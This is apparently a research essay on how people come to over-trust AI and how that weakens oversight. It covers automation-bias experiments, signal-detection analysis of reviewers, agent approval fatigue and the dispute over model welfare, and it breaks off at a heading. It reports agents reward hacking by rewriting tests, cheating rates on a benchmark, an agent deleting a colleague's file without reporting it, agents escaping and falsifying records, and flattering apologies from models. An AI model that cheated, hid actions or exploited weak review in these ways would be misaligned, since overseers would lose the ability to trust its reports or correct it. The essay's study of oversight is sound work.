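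Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but did not take its advice more often. Asking only about general trust could therefore have misled researchers into concluding that belief in machine consciousness makes people deferential.

People may also rely on a system they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said AI was unreliable but used it anyway, and avoided human experts they trusted more. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person, and AI was available late at night. Similarly, radiologists who say they are sceptical of their hospital's software may still rely on its flags at the end of a long shift.

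Behaviour can be hard to interpret too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an adviser, and then answer those five again. In one experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. They may have trusted the AI more, or it may have argued better. Another experiment favours the second explanation. Conversations with the AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer, even though people knew in both cases that the advice came from an AI. But a record of being right increased the AI advisers' influence more than the humans', which skill at arguing does not easily explain. People may see a few right answers as a sign of general ability when they come from a machine, but as luck when they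 come from a stranger.

### When a powerful mind is frightening

People can believe an AI system has a powerful mind without liking the idea. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. The descriptions varied by group in whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and once decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The sentient Corion had moods and felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze.

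Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations. Describing Corion as autonomous increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and autonomy did not increase support for banning advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived harm in only one of three experiments. It raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and did not change it in the last.

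Agency includes both the ability to carry out a plan and the freedom to choose one's own. This distinction may explain why people trusted a robot more when it could plan and control itself, as Oudah and colleagues found, but worried about an autonomous assistant. The robot in the trust game had self-control, while the assistant, Corion, abandoned its work to read about the weather. Someone could admire a mind like Corion's and still not want to rely on it for tasks such as accounting.

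Pauketat and colleagues did not measure whether people would follow Corion's advice, so the effect of this fear on deference is unknown. The fear could make overseers more careful, or it could leave their trust in particular answers unchanged.

Believing that an AI has feelings may affect an overseer's decision to stop it more than their decision to follow it. In the two largest experiments, people who read that Corion was sentient agreed more strongly that AI systems deserve respectful treatment, and players in the dictator game gave more to a robot that could feel pain. An overseer who thought a system could suffer might hesitate to shut it down even while doubting its answers. An overseer who saw it as godlike, with a superior mind and few feelings, would have less reason to worry about hurting it but might question whether a human had the right to overrule it.

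## What misplaced trust does to the detection of errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs in a month and 40 of them are faulty. Its overseer checks a random half of the outputs and catches 80% of the faults in that half, or 16 of the 40. If the overseer trusts the system more and checks only a tenth of the outputs with the same skill, they catch about 3.

Misplaced trust can let errors through even when an overseer checks everything. The overseer may dismiss a warning sign, or may look for honest mistakes and never ask whether the system is cheating.

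### Checking less

The overseer who checks a tenth of the outputs also underestimates how often the system fails. They have found 3 faults in a batch of 1,000 outputs, and unless they remember that they checked only 100, the error rate seems to be 0.3% when it is actually 4%. An overseer who already believed the system rarely erred will see this as confirmation and may check even less next month.

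Overseers rarely check at random, and those who know where a system is weak will find more faults than random checks would. But to find 16 faults in 100 checks while still catching 80% of those present, they would have to choose a batch with 20 faults, five times the usual rate. Choosing such a batch requires knowing how the system fails, and people who think it never fails have no reason to learn this.

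Trust is only one influence on how much people check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI agents, found that they adjusted their oversight to the risk, the task's importance and the time available, as well as to their trust in the agent. The researchers also warn that people who keep approving an agent's requests may just be tired. Someone who checks little may therefore still have a low opinion of the system.

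### Discounting warnings

Now suppose that the overseer looks at every output and notices something odd in one, such as a reference that does not support the claim it follows. This sign is 20 times more likely in a faulty output than in a sound one. An overseer who correctly expects 4% of outputs to be faulty starts with odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 24, or a 45% chance that the output is faulty, so they investigate. An overseer who expects only 0.1% to be faulty starts with odds of 1 to 999, which become 20 to 999, or a 2% chance, so they move on.

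More signs would eventually persuade the second overseer too. If the same output shows a second sign, independent of the first and equally strong, the chance of an error rises to 29%, and a third such sign raises it to 89%. Underestimating the error rate delays the discovery but doesn't prevent it, as long as the overseer keeps adding up the evidence.

People may not carry their suspicion over from one warning sign to the next. An overseer who decides that a 2% chance of a problem is not worth pursuing, and forgets about it, starts again from 0.1% when the next sign appears, so a hundred warnings have no more effect than one. The Azande did something similar with their poison oracle, explaining each failure separately and never counting the failures together.

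### Never considering bad faith

If an overseer thinks that cheating is impossible, no amount of evidence will change their mind, because evidence multiplies the odds they started with, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. They will instead treat the evidence as support for a more innocent explanation.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and its log shows that it edited the file containing the tests. The table uses invented figures to compare an overseer who correctly weighs the possibility of cheating with one who rules it out and counts such jobs as sound.

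| Explanation | Share of jobs | How often the agent edits the tests | Chance after seeing the edit | Chance for an overseer who rules out cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 95% | 1% | 54% | 83% |
| Honest mistake | 4% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Cheating | 1% | 60% | 34% | 0% |

After seeing the edit, the overseer who rules out cheating raises their estimate of the chance of an honest mistake from 4% to 17%, and may well look for a bug. But they will probably do this by running the tests, and an agent that has rewritten the tests will pass them.

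An agent can cheat in this sense without evil intent. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds a way to satisfy a check without doing the job, and training that rewards passing the check can produce this behavior. Whatever the cause, the result looks successful, so the overseer has the same difficulty detecting it. People who find an assistant clever also tend to think it means well, so an overseer impressed by an agent's ability may be especially unlikely to look for cheating.

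How much concern cheating warrants depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

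At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in one or two of 200 such runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 126. The rates also change what an overseer should conclude from a warning. If a warning is 20 times more likely when an agent has cheated than when it hasn't, it raises the chance that the agent cheated to 14% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 63% for Gemini 4 Neon and 97% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The rates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test whether agents would cheat, so agents should cheat less on jobs that offer no tempting shortcut.

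The setting can affect whether agents cheat as much as the model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any submissions to read. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, with 34% of agents cheating afterward.

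In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because cheating clusters in this way, an overseer who samples twenty jobs from one part of such a network and finds no cheating has learned little about the rest.

Finding almost no cheating would not justify ruling it out, because measurements miss cases. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a language model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions to look for cheating. Its 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some instances.

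### Failing to see an error and declining to call it one

A reviewer who passes a faulty output either noticed nothing wrong or noticed something and let it go. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate these two cases. It assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty outputs usually seem more suspicious than sound ones, but not always, so the reviewer has to decide how suspicious an output must seem before they object.

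Two numbers from the reviewer's record are enough to estimate what happened. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that they flag. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

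Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and it is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting. A positive criterion means they lean towards letting outputs pass.

| Reviewer | Faults flagged (H) | Sound outputs flagged (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
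| Sees less | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Reluctant to object | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |

The reluctant reviewer misses the most faults, even though they can tell faulty work from sound work just as well as the careful reviewer. Their low false-alarm rate shows that they miss faults because they are reluctant to flag them. A study that reported only missed faults would make them look like the least skilled of the three.

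Reluctance to object is often sensible. If faults are rare and false alarms waste time, a reviewer should require stronger suspicion before objecting. Under the usual assumption that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(β) ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. β is the number of sound outputs per faulty one, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a missed fault.

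By this formula, a false belief about the error rate can make a reviewer miss many more faults, even if their ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones is unchanged. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, and missing a fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If they correctly expect 4% of outputs to be faulty, β is 24 ÷ 20, or 1.2, and the best criterion is 0.09. They will catch 82% of the faults, or about 33 of the 40 in the opening example. If they expect only 0.1% to be faulty, β is about 50 and the best criterion appears to be 1.96. They will then catch 17% of the faults, or about 7.

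A belief that a system never errs could also reduce sensitivity, because reviewers who expect to find nothing may read too quickly to notice much. Signal detection applies only to the outputs that reviewers examine. Experiments on misplaced trust therefore need to record how much people check as well as how often they object, and include enough sound outputs to measure false alarms.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

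In the best-known medical experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious the scan looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for radiologists at three levels of experience.

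| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists seem to have trusted the system more than ten right answers in a row justified. A system that is wrong one time in ten still gets ten in a row right 35% of the time, so even those who were impressed had good reason to expect some errors. The very experienced radiologists saw the same ten suggestions as everyone else but resisted the wrong ones that followed much more often. This suggests that their knowledge of mammograms, or their trust in their own reading, mattered more than what they had learned about the AI.

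Comparing radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions exaggerates the harm of the wrong ones, because the right ones presumably helped. We cannot tell from the figures how many of the twelve mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own, or whether a radiologist who accepted a wrong rating had failed to see the problem or had seen it and deferred. The figures measure over-reliance, but they do not measure what kind of mind, if any, the radiologists attributed to the AI.

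An AI system can also lead readers of medical scans to see problems that aren't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, with and without an AI system's marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the marks and 23.3% of the time with them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

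Unlike the mammogram figures, these compare the same scans with and without AI, so they show more directly that the marks changed people's readings. But each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so the lack of any change among the very experienced readers could be due to chance. The experiment also concerns the AI's false alarms, and a reader who can recognise a harmless bulge when the AI marks it might still overlook an aneurysm that the AI leaves unmarked.

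*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted every answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

All these experiments include far more faults than ordinary work does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this issue by giving radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas very few women in routine screening do. People who see a fault every few cases stay alert for the next, so those who see one a month may miss a larger share of faults than participants in an experiment do.

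### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants what they believed about the AI's abilities in general, which nobody asked readers in the medical experiments. Participants played a drone operator. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking the people in each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol had been on it. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

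The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinion was random. In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanlike robot that was either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

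Since there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed was right only when the participant had been wrong. That was about 28% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second, so participants would have done best to keep their own answers. They could not have known this, because nobody told them which answers were correct. Their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. It was reasonable to change their answers if they believed the robot was better at the task, but they were mistaken to believe this without evidence of how well it performed.

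People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often in both experiments. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not just to conform. But people rated the robot after the task, so those who had often deferred may have called it intelligent to justify doing so. The robot's physical presence did not affect how often people deferred, and humanlike behaviour had little effect. People changed their answers 67.9% of the time for the talking humanoid and 65.1% for a plain machine that only displayed text.

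Participants gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones when the robot disagreed, so they could still partly tell the two apart. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, as signal detection theory would predict if they considered killing a civilian the worse mistake. Neither tendency was enough to offset their trust in the robot's random advice.

Soldiers might be harder to influence than students and online volunteers, and moral questions might invite less deference than visual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one participant wrote. Nobody reported following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people can be influenced without noticing,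 as apparently happened to most participants who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, so the written comments may understate the robot's influence.

### Readable text with content missing

Reviewers often have the original text in front of them, which should make omissions easy to find. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for translation. They told 306 English speakers that a system called TransLingo had translated a passage into Chinese and back. Participants saw the original beside the final English version and rated the translation's quality against the original.

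In fact the researchers had prepared every text. Some originals were simple stories and others came from an old English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. ChatGPT wrote an easy-to-read version of each original, and a researcher then restored some of what it left out. The table shows how many of the content words found in either text appear in both.

| Original | Version | Content words shared | Quality rating out of 7 |
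|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Easy to read | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple story | Content restored | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Easy to read | 14% | 5.21 |
| *Meditations* | Content restored | 45% | 5.23 |

Readers of the simple stories rated the fuller version higher. Readers of the *Meditations* rated the two versions almost identically, although one shared three times as many content words with the original. Paraphrase alone reduces word overlap, but an automatic measure of similarity in meaning also favoured the restored version.

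The participants also rated how intelligent TransLingo was, how well it could understand, anticipate and plan, and how much they trusted it. The fuller version of the stories received higher ratings on all three, but there was no reliable difference for the *Meditations*, so the omissions that readers did not penalise did no detectable harm to the system's reputation. This suggests that an inflated belief can also last because a text is too hard to check, and readers never notice the errors that should correct the belief.

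The study does not establish that readers missed the omissions, because Mao and colleagues asked for one overall rating and did not ask anyone to mark what was missing. Some readers may have noticed that a 72-word sentence had lost half its content and welcomed the cut. The researchers also used only two texts of each kind and collected ratings of the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025. People's expectations of AI changed a great deal in that time, though that does not easily explain why the versions differed for one kind of text and not for the other.

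This result is a problem for oversight because reviewers add the most value on hard material. Someone checking an AI summary against a long contract is in much the same position as the readers of Marcus Aurelius. A reviewer who thinks highly of the system has even less reason to work through the difficult original.

### Approving what agents do

People who supervise agents often have to approve an action before they can see its result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some tools call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request lacked information the user needed. A few reports involved both.

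Users can switch on automatic approval without believing that the agent is infallible. The paper explains that they accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Some requests also give users too little information to judge them. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands, so the user cannot tell a harmless request from a harmful one. In signal detection terms, the user's sensitivity is close to zero. A more suspicious user would only block more requests of every kind, including those for useful actions.

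Even when a request is clear, it can leave out information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, reading a client's file may be fine, and so may emailing a supplier, but an agent that does one after the other could leak the file. The paper also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

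Letting users write an agent's rules in advance does not necessarily make them stricter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote such rules, choosing for each kind of consequence whether to allow it, forbid it or be asked. The agent then attempted some actions that the job required and others that went beyond it. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked less of this overreach than participants who only approved or refused actions as they came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under participants' own rules, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

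These users saw fewer requests about overreach than the others and still approved a larger share of them, so fatigue from too many requests is an unlikely explanation. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already under control. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they saw requests only about the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. But when the researchers compared the same seven actions in every group, these users had the highest approval rate for each.

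*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement, reports that agent developers Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Approval fatigue occurs when people get used to an agent's requests for approval and stop reading them. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

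Approval rates alone are an unreliable measure of supervision, because users who approve more do not always supervise less. According to the same document, Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. The experienced users may have shifted their attention from individual requests to the overall course of the work, which would be an improvement if most requests are uninformative.

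### Whether a godlike belief has led to a missed error

None of these experiments links missed errors to the attribution of a godlike mind, and most did not test for a link. The figures on mammograms, aneurysms and agents' actions measure over-reliance, which could come from awe, tiredness, poor information or reasonable respect for a system that had been right ten times in a row.

Two of the studies measured beliefs about the AI's mind. Mao and colleagues asked about TransLingo's intelligence and its capacity to understand and plan, but they did not test whether people who rated it higher overlooked more of what was missing. Holbrook and colleagues come closest to showing such a link, since people who thought the robot more intelligent also abandoned more of their answers to follow it. But they measured an ordinary belief in the robot's intelligence, which the average participant rated at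 about 4 out of 5 after the robot had told them it could be wrong.

To test directly whether belief in a godlike AI makes people excuse its errors, researchers could first ask reviewers how many faults they expect, then show them a mix of faulty and sound outputs. They could then calculate each reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell faulty outputs from sound ones) and criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a fault). If the belief does make people excuse errors, reviewers who expect no faults should have the same sensitivity as the others but report far fewer faults, even after seeing one they cannot deny.

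Such a study would have to seek out people who hold a belief of this kind. If one person in a thousand did, the 558 people in Holbrook and colleagues' two experiments would more likely than not have included none of them. Yet those 558 people changed their minds in most cases where a robot disagreed with them at random, so a belief that rare could not explain much of the deference.

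## What brings trust back into line with reliability

The best remedy for trusting AI systems too much depends on why people do it. If people think of AI as godlike, companies and journalists should describe it differently. If the cause is ordinary habits such as saving effort, designers should change the interface and the task. If much of the trust is earned, users mainly need to know which jobs a system does well.

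A remedy can also make things worse by making people too suspicious. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no answers right, and users follow 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A warning then makes them 10 percentage points less likely to follow an answer, whether it is right or wrong. They follow one fewer wrong answer but reject nine more right ones, so they make eight more mistakes. To improve decisions, a remedy usually has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

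### Describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing AI differently changes what people believe about it. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The "machine" video explained that a language model writes by predicting the next word, the "tool" video showed tasks it can help with, and the "companion" video presented it as a social partner. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

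People who watched the video presenting AI as a companion rated AI higher than the other groups did on cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Those who watched the machine or tool video did not attribute less of a mind to AI than people who saw no video. Viewers of the tool video also trusted AI's results more than viewers of the companion video did, so calling AI a tool may not make people more careful.

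In August 2025 the researchers showed the videos to another 604 people and also measured their behavior. Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions, reading a response from a fictional AI system called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses were self-contradictory. One response contained the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

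People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos did not significantly change this rate. However, those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% for all participants, and were no less likely to agree with the consistent ones. Overseers need this kind of selective caution, but it could not help much in this experiment because right and wrong answers were equally likely to come with a contradiction. With a real system, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers. Chen and colleagues did not compare how the videos affected agreement with right and wrong answers, so their results do not show that explaining how AI works reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

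The results are some evidence against the idea that changing people's beliefs about AI's mind will change how far they follow it. But no video described AI as an oracle, and a companion is more like a friend than a god. The effect of the messages may also fade as people use AI. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated AI's cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave lower ratings than those who rated them before.

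Changing an AI product may do more to correct people's trust in it than changing how it is described. In Dreyfuss and Raux's small experiment, presenting an AI system as a black box, without a name or typed-out answers, seems to have reduced people's over-reliance on it for easy problems without discouraging them from using it for hard ones. But a plainer product may be less pleasant to use.

### The dispute over treating models as moral beings

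In autumn 2026 some of the industry's leaders argued publicly about how AI companies should regard their models. According to Elizabeth Dias's New York Times report, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting thinkers from different faiths in autumn 2025. Anthropic brought dozens of religious scholars to private meetings, and many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. The company wanted to discuss whether AI models might be conscious and to learn how to use religious traditions to teach the models moral conduct. Olah reasoned that the world would be safer if the models themselves chose to do good.

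Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part. Many arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings. Some remained uneasy about the idea, but many left ready to take it seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. Rabbi Mois Navon, who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of conscious machines, noticed over dinner that Anthropic's leaders were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". The company said its aim was to protect humanity, but some participants thought it was also quite concerned with protecting Claude.

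Berkowitz adds that Olah considered having models confess their mistakes in something like the Catholic sense, which would also shape their later behaviour. Before a Vatican event in May, Olah also tried to persuade the pope's advisers to take the prospect of conscious models more seriously.

On 3 October, four days after the New York Times published the report, Altman wrote a post against ascribing "religious force" to models or surrendering human judgement to them. He did not name Anthropic. Jon Barron, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was blunter, saying he was disturbed by colleagues who kept trying to raise the moral standing of AI models. He urged researchers to concentrate on helping people.

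Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). An average avoids choosing one tradition, but someone still has to set the weights. The article also reports an anthropologist's warning that using religion to teach AI morals can favour some traditions and distort others.

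The case for treating a model as a possible moral being is mainly an argument for caution. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), but that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". Nobody has a test that could settle it. If models can suffer, ignoring this could do enormous harm, because companies run so many copies of them. Some precautions take little effort by comparison. For example, Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3 about its preferences when retiring the model.

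Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, makes the fullest case against Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness. He said he shared Anthropic's focus on safety, as Dastin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*. But in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that the company's approach is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have an inner self. He also objects that Anthropic trains Claude to imitate human traits, which makes it seem to have a self that needs protection. He thinks consciousness is probably possible only in living things, and that a system trained to believe it has rights may be impossible to control.

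The circularity argument is convincing but limited. If a company trains a model to talk about its inner life in a certain way, the talk is poor evidence that the model has one, but a trained denial would be equally poor evidence that it doesn't. Suleyman also states flatly that AI systems are not conscious, although he accepts that the science is unsettled and that consciousness only "may" depend on biology. Those premises better support thinking that AI consciousness is unlikely than ruling it out.

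Suleyman's argument about control raises a real danger, but his main example does not test it. He describes about 1,200 AI agents that broke out onto the internet and falsified their records while trying to maximise a benchmark score, and asks readers to imagine how much worse they might have been if they had also believed that people were violating their rights. Nobody has shown that training a model to regard itself as a possible moral patient makes it harder to control, or that training it to have good character makes it reliably safer. Commercial interests also complicate the dispute, because Altman, Barron and Suleyman all work for Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic may benefit if customers think of Claude as someone.

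Altman's post combined caring about a being's welfare with accepting its judgement, but people can do the first without the second, as they do with dogs. In the population task by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more often, and the companion video made people attribute more feeling to AI without making them agree with Theta more. So there is little evidence that concern for a model's welfare leads people to surrender their judgement to it. However, months of talks with a company's leaders could affect someone more than a five-minute video does.

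### What companies ask of their models

In published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to respect users' judgement. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude, to offer balanced perspectives, and to be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, so Claude need not teach programming to someone who only wants working code. It also compares healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, trust that makes sense only if the source is reliable and people would notice if it stopped being so. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, not to flatter them, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

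These rules are meant to calibrate trust, but writing them down does not ensure that models follow them. Companies also have a reason to relax them, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than other conversations.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, published in September 2026, tested how 14 models respond to disagreement. The researchers asked each model a question, challenged its answer, and had another language model classify the reply. They put 2,310 scripted challenges to each model, which produced 32,340 replies in total. The challenges ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false", and some questioned the model's right to give advice.

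Models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. In most of the rest, they replaced it with another. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, whether or not they changed their answer. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the original claim. Apologies were therefore only about 1.3 times as common in replies that changed the claim as in replies that kept it. A user who hears "you're right, I apologise" and assumes the model has corrected itself will often be wrong.

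When challenged on factual questions, the models were usually right to keep their claims, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. The researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike, and did not report how much more often models gave way when they were wrong, which an overseer needs to know. Suppose that a model is wrong 4% of the time, and that it gives way to 60% of challenges when it is wrong and 15% when it is right. When it gives way, the chance that its first answer was wrong is only 14%, so an overseer who takes giving way as proof of error would reject many correct answers.

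GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. A model's capability did not consistently predict how often it dropped its claim, so the researchers attribute the differences to how companies train their models.

When users challenged advice, models often referred them to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. Such replies don't present the model as an all-knowing authority. Models gave these referrals in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law. The rate was lowest, at about 15%, for politics and religion, where there is no obvious expert to ask.

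### Wording that conveys real uncertainty

If people judge answers by how they sound, a model should sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The researchers attributed the improvement to people following fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

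Steyvers and colleagues, who found that long explanations made readers too confident, also rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Readers then estimated the model's accuracy more realistically and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. These results are among the most encouraging for any remedy, because greater suspicion alone would not have made readers more discerning.

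The wording helps only if the model expresses more confidence when it is more likely to be right. A model that hedges every answer has the same effect as the stern warning, and one that is confidently wrong will make its worst errors more persuasive. Even well-placed trust may not be enough to improve decisions. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing people a model's confidence in each prediction helped them decide when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can improve on a doubtful answer only if they have relevant information that the system lacks.

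### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so those most inclined to accept an answer without checking may gain the least.

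Answering first could also increase under-reliance, because people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people guessed first and then moved less than halfway towards the advice, though they should have relied on it much more. Answering first is therefore best suited to tasks where people are about as good as the system. If a system read scans much better than doctors do, a hospital that had doctors answer first would pay for a second reading of every scan and might get worse decisions.

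An independent first answer also records what the overseer thought before the AI influenced them. Managers can use this record to tell whether the overseer is correcting the system's errors or adding new ones.

### Planting known faults

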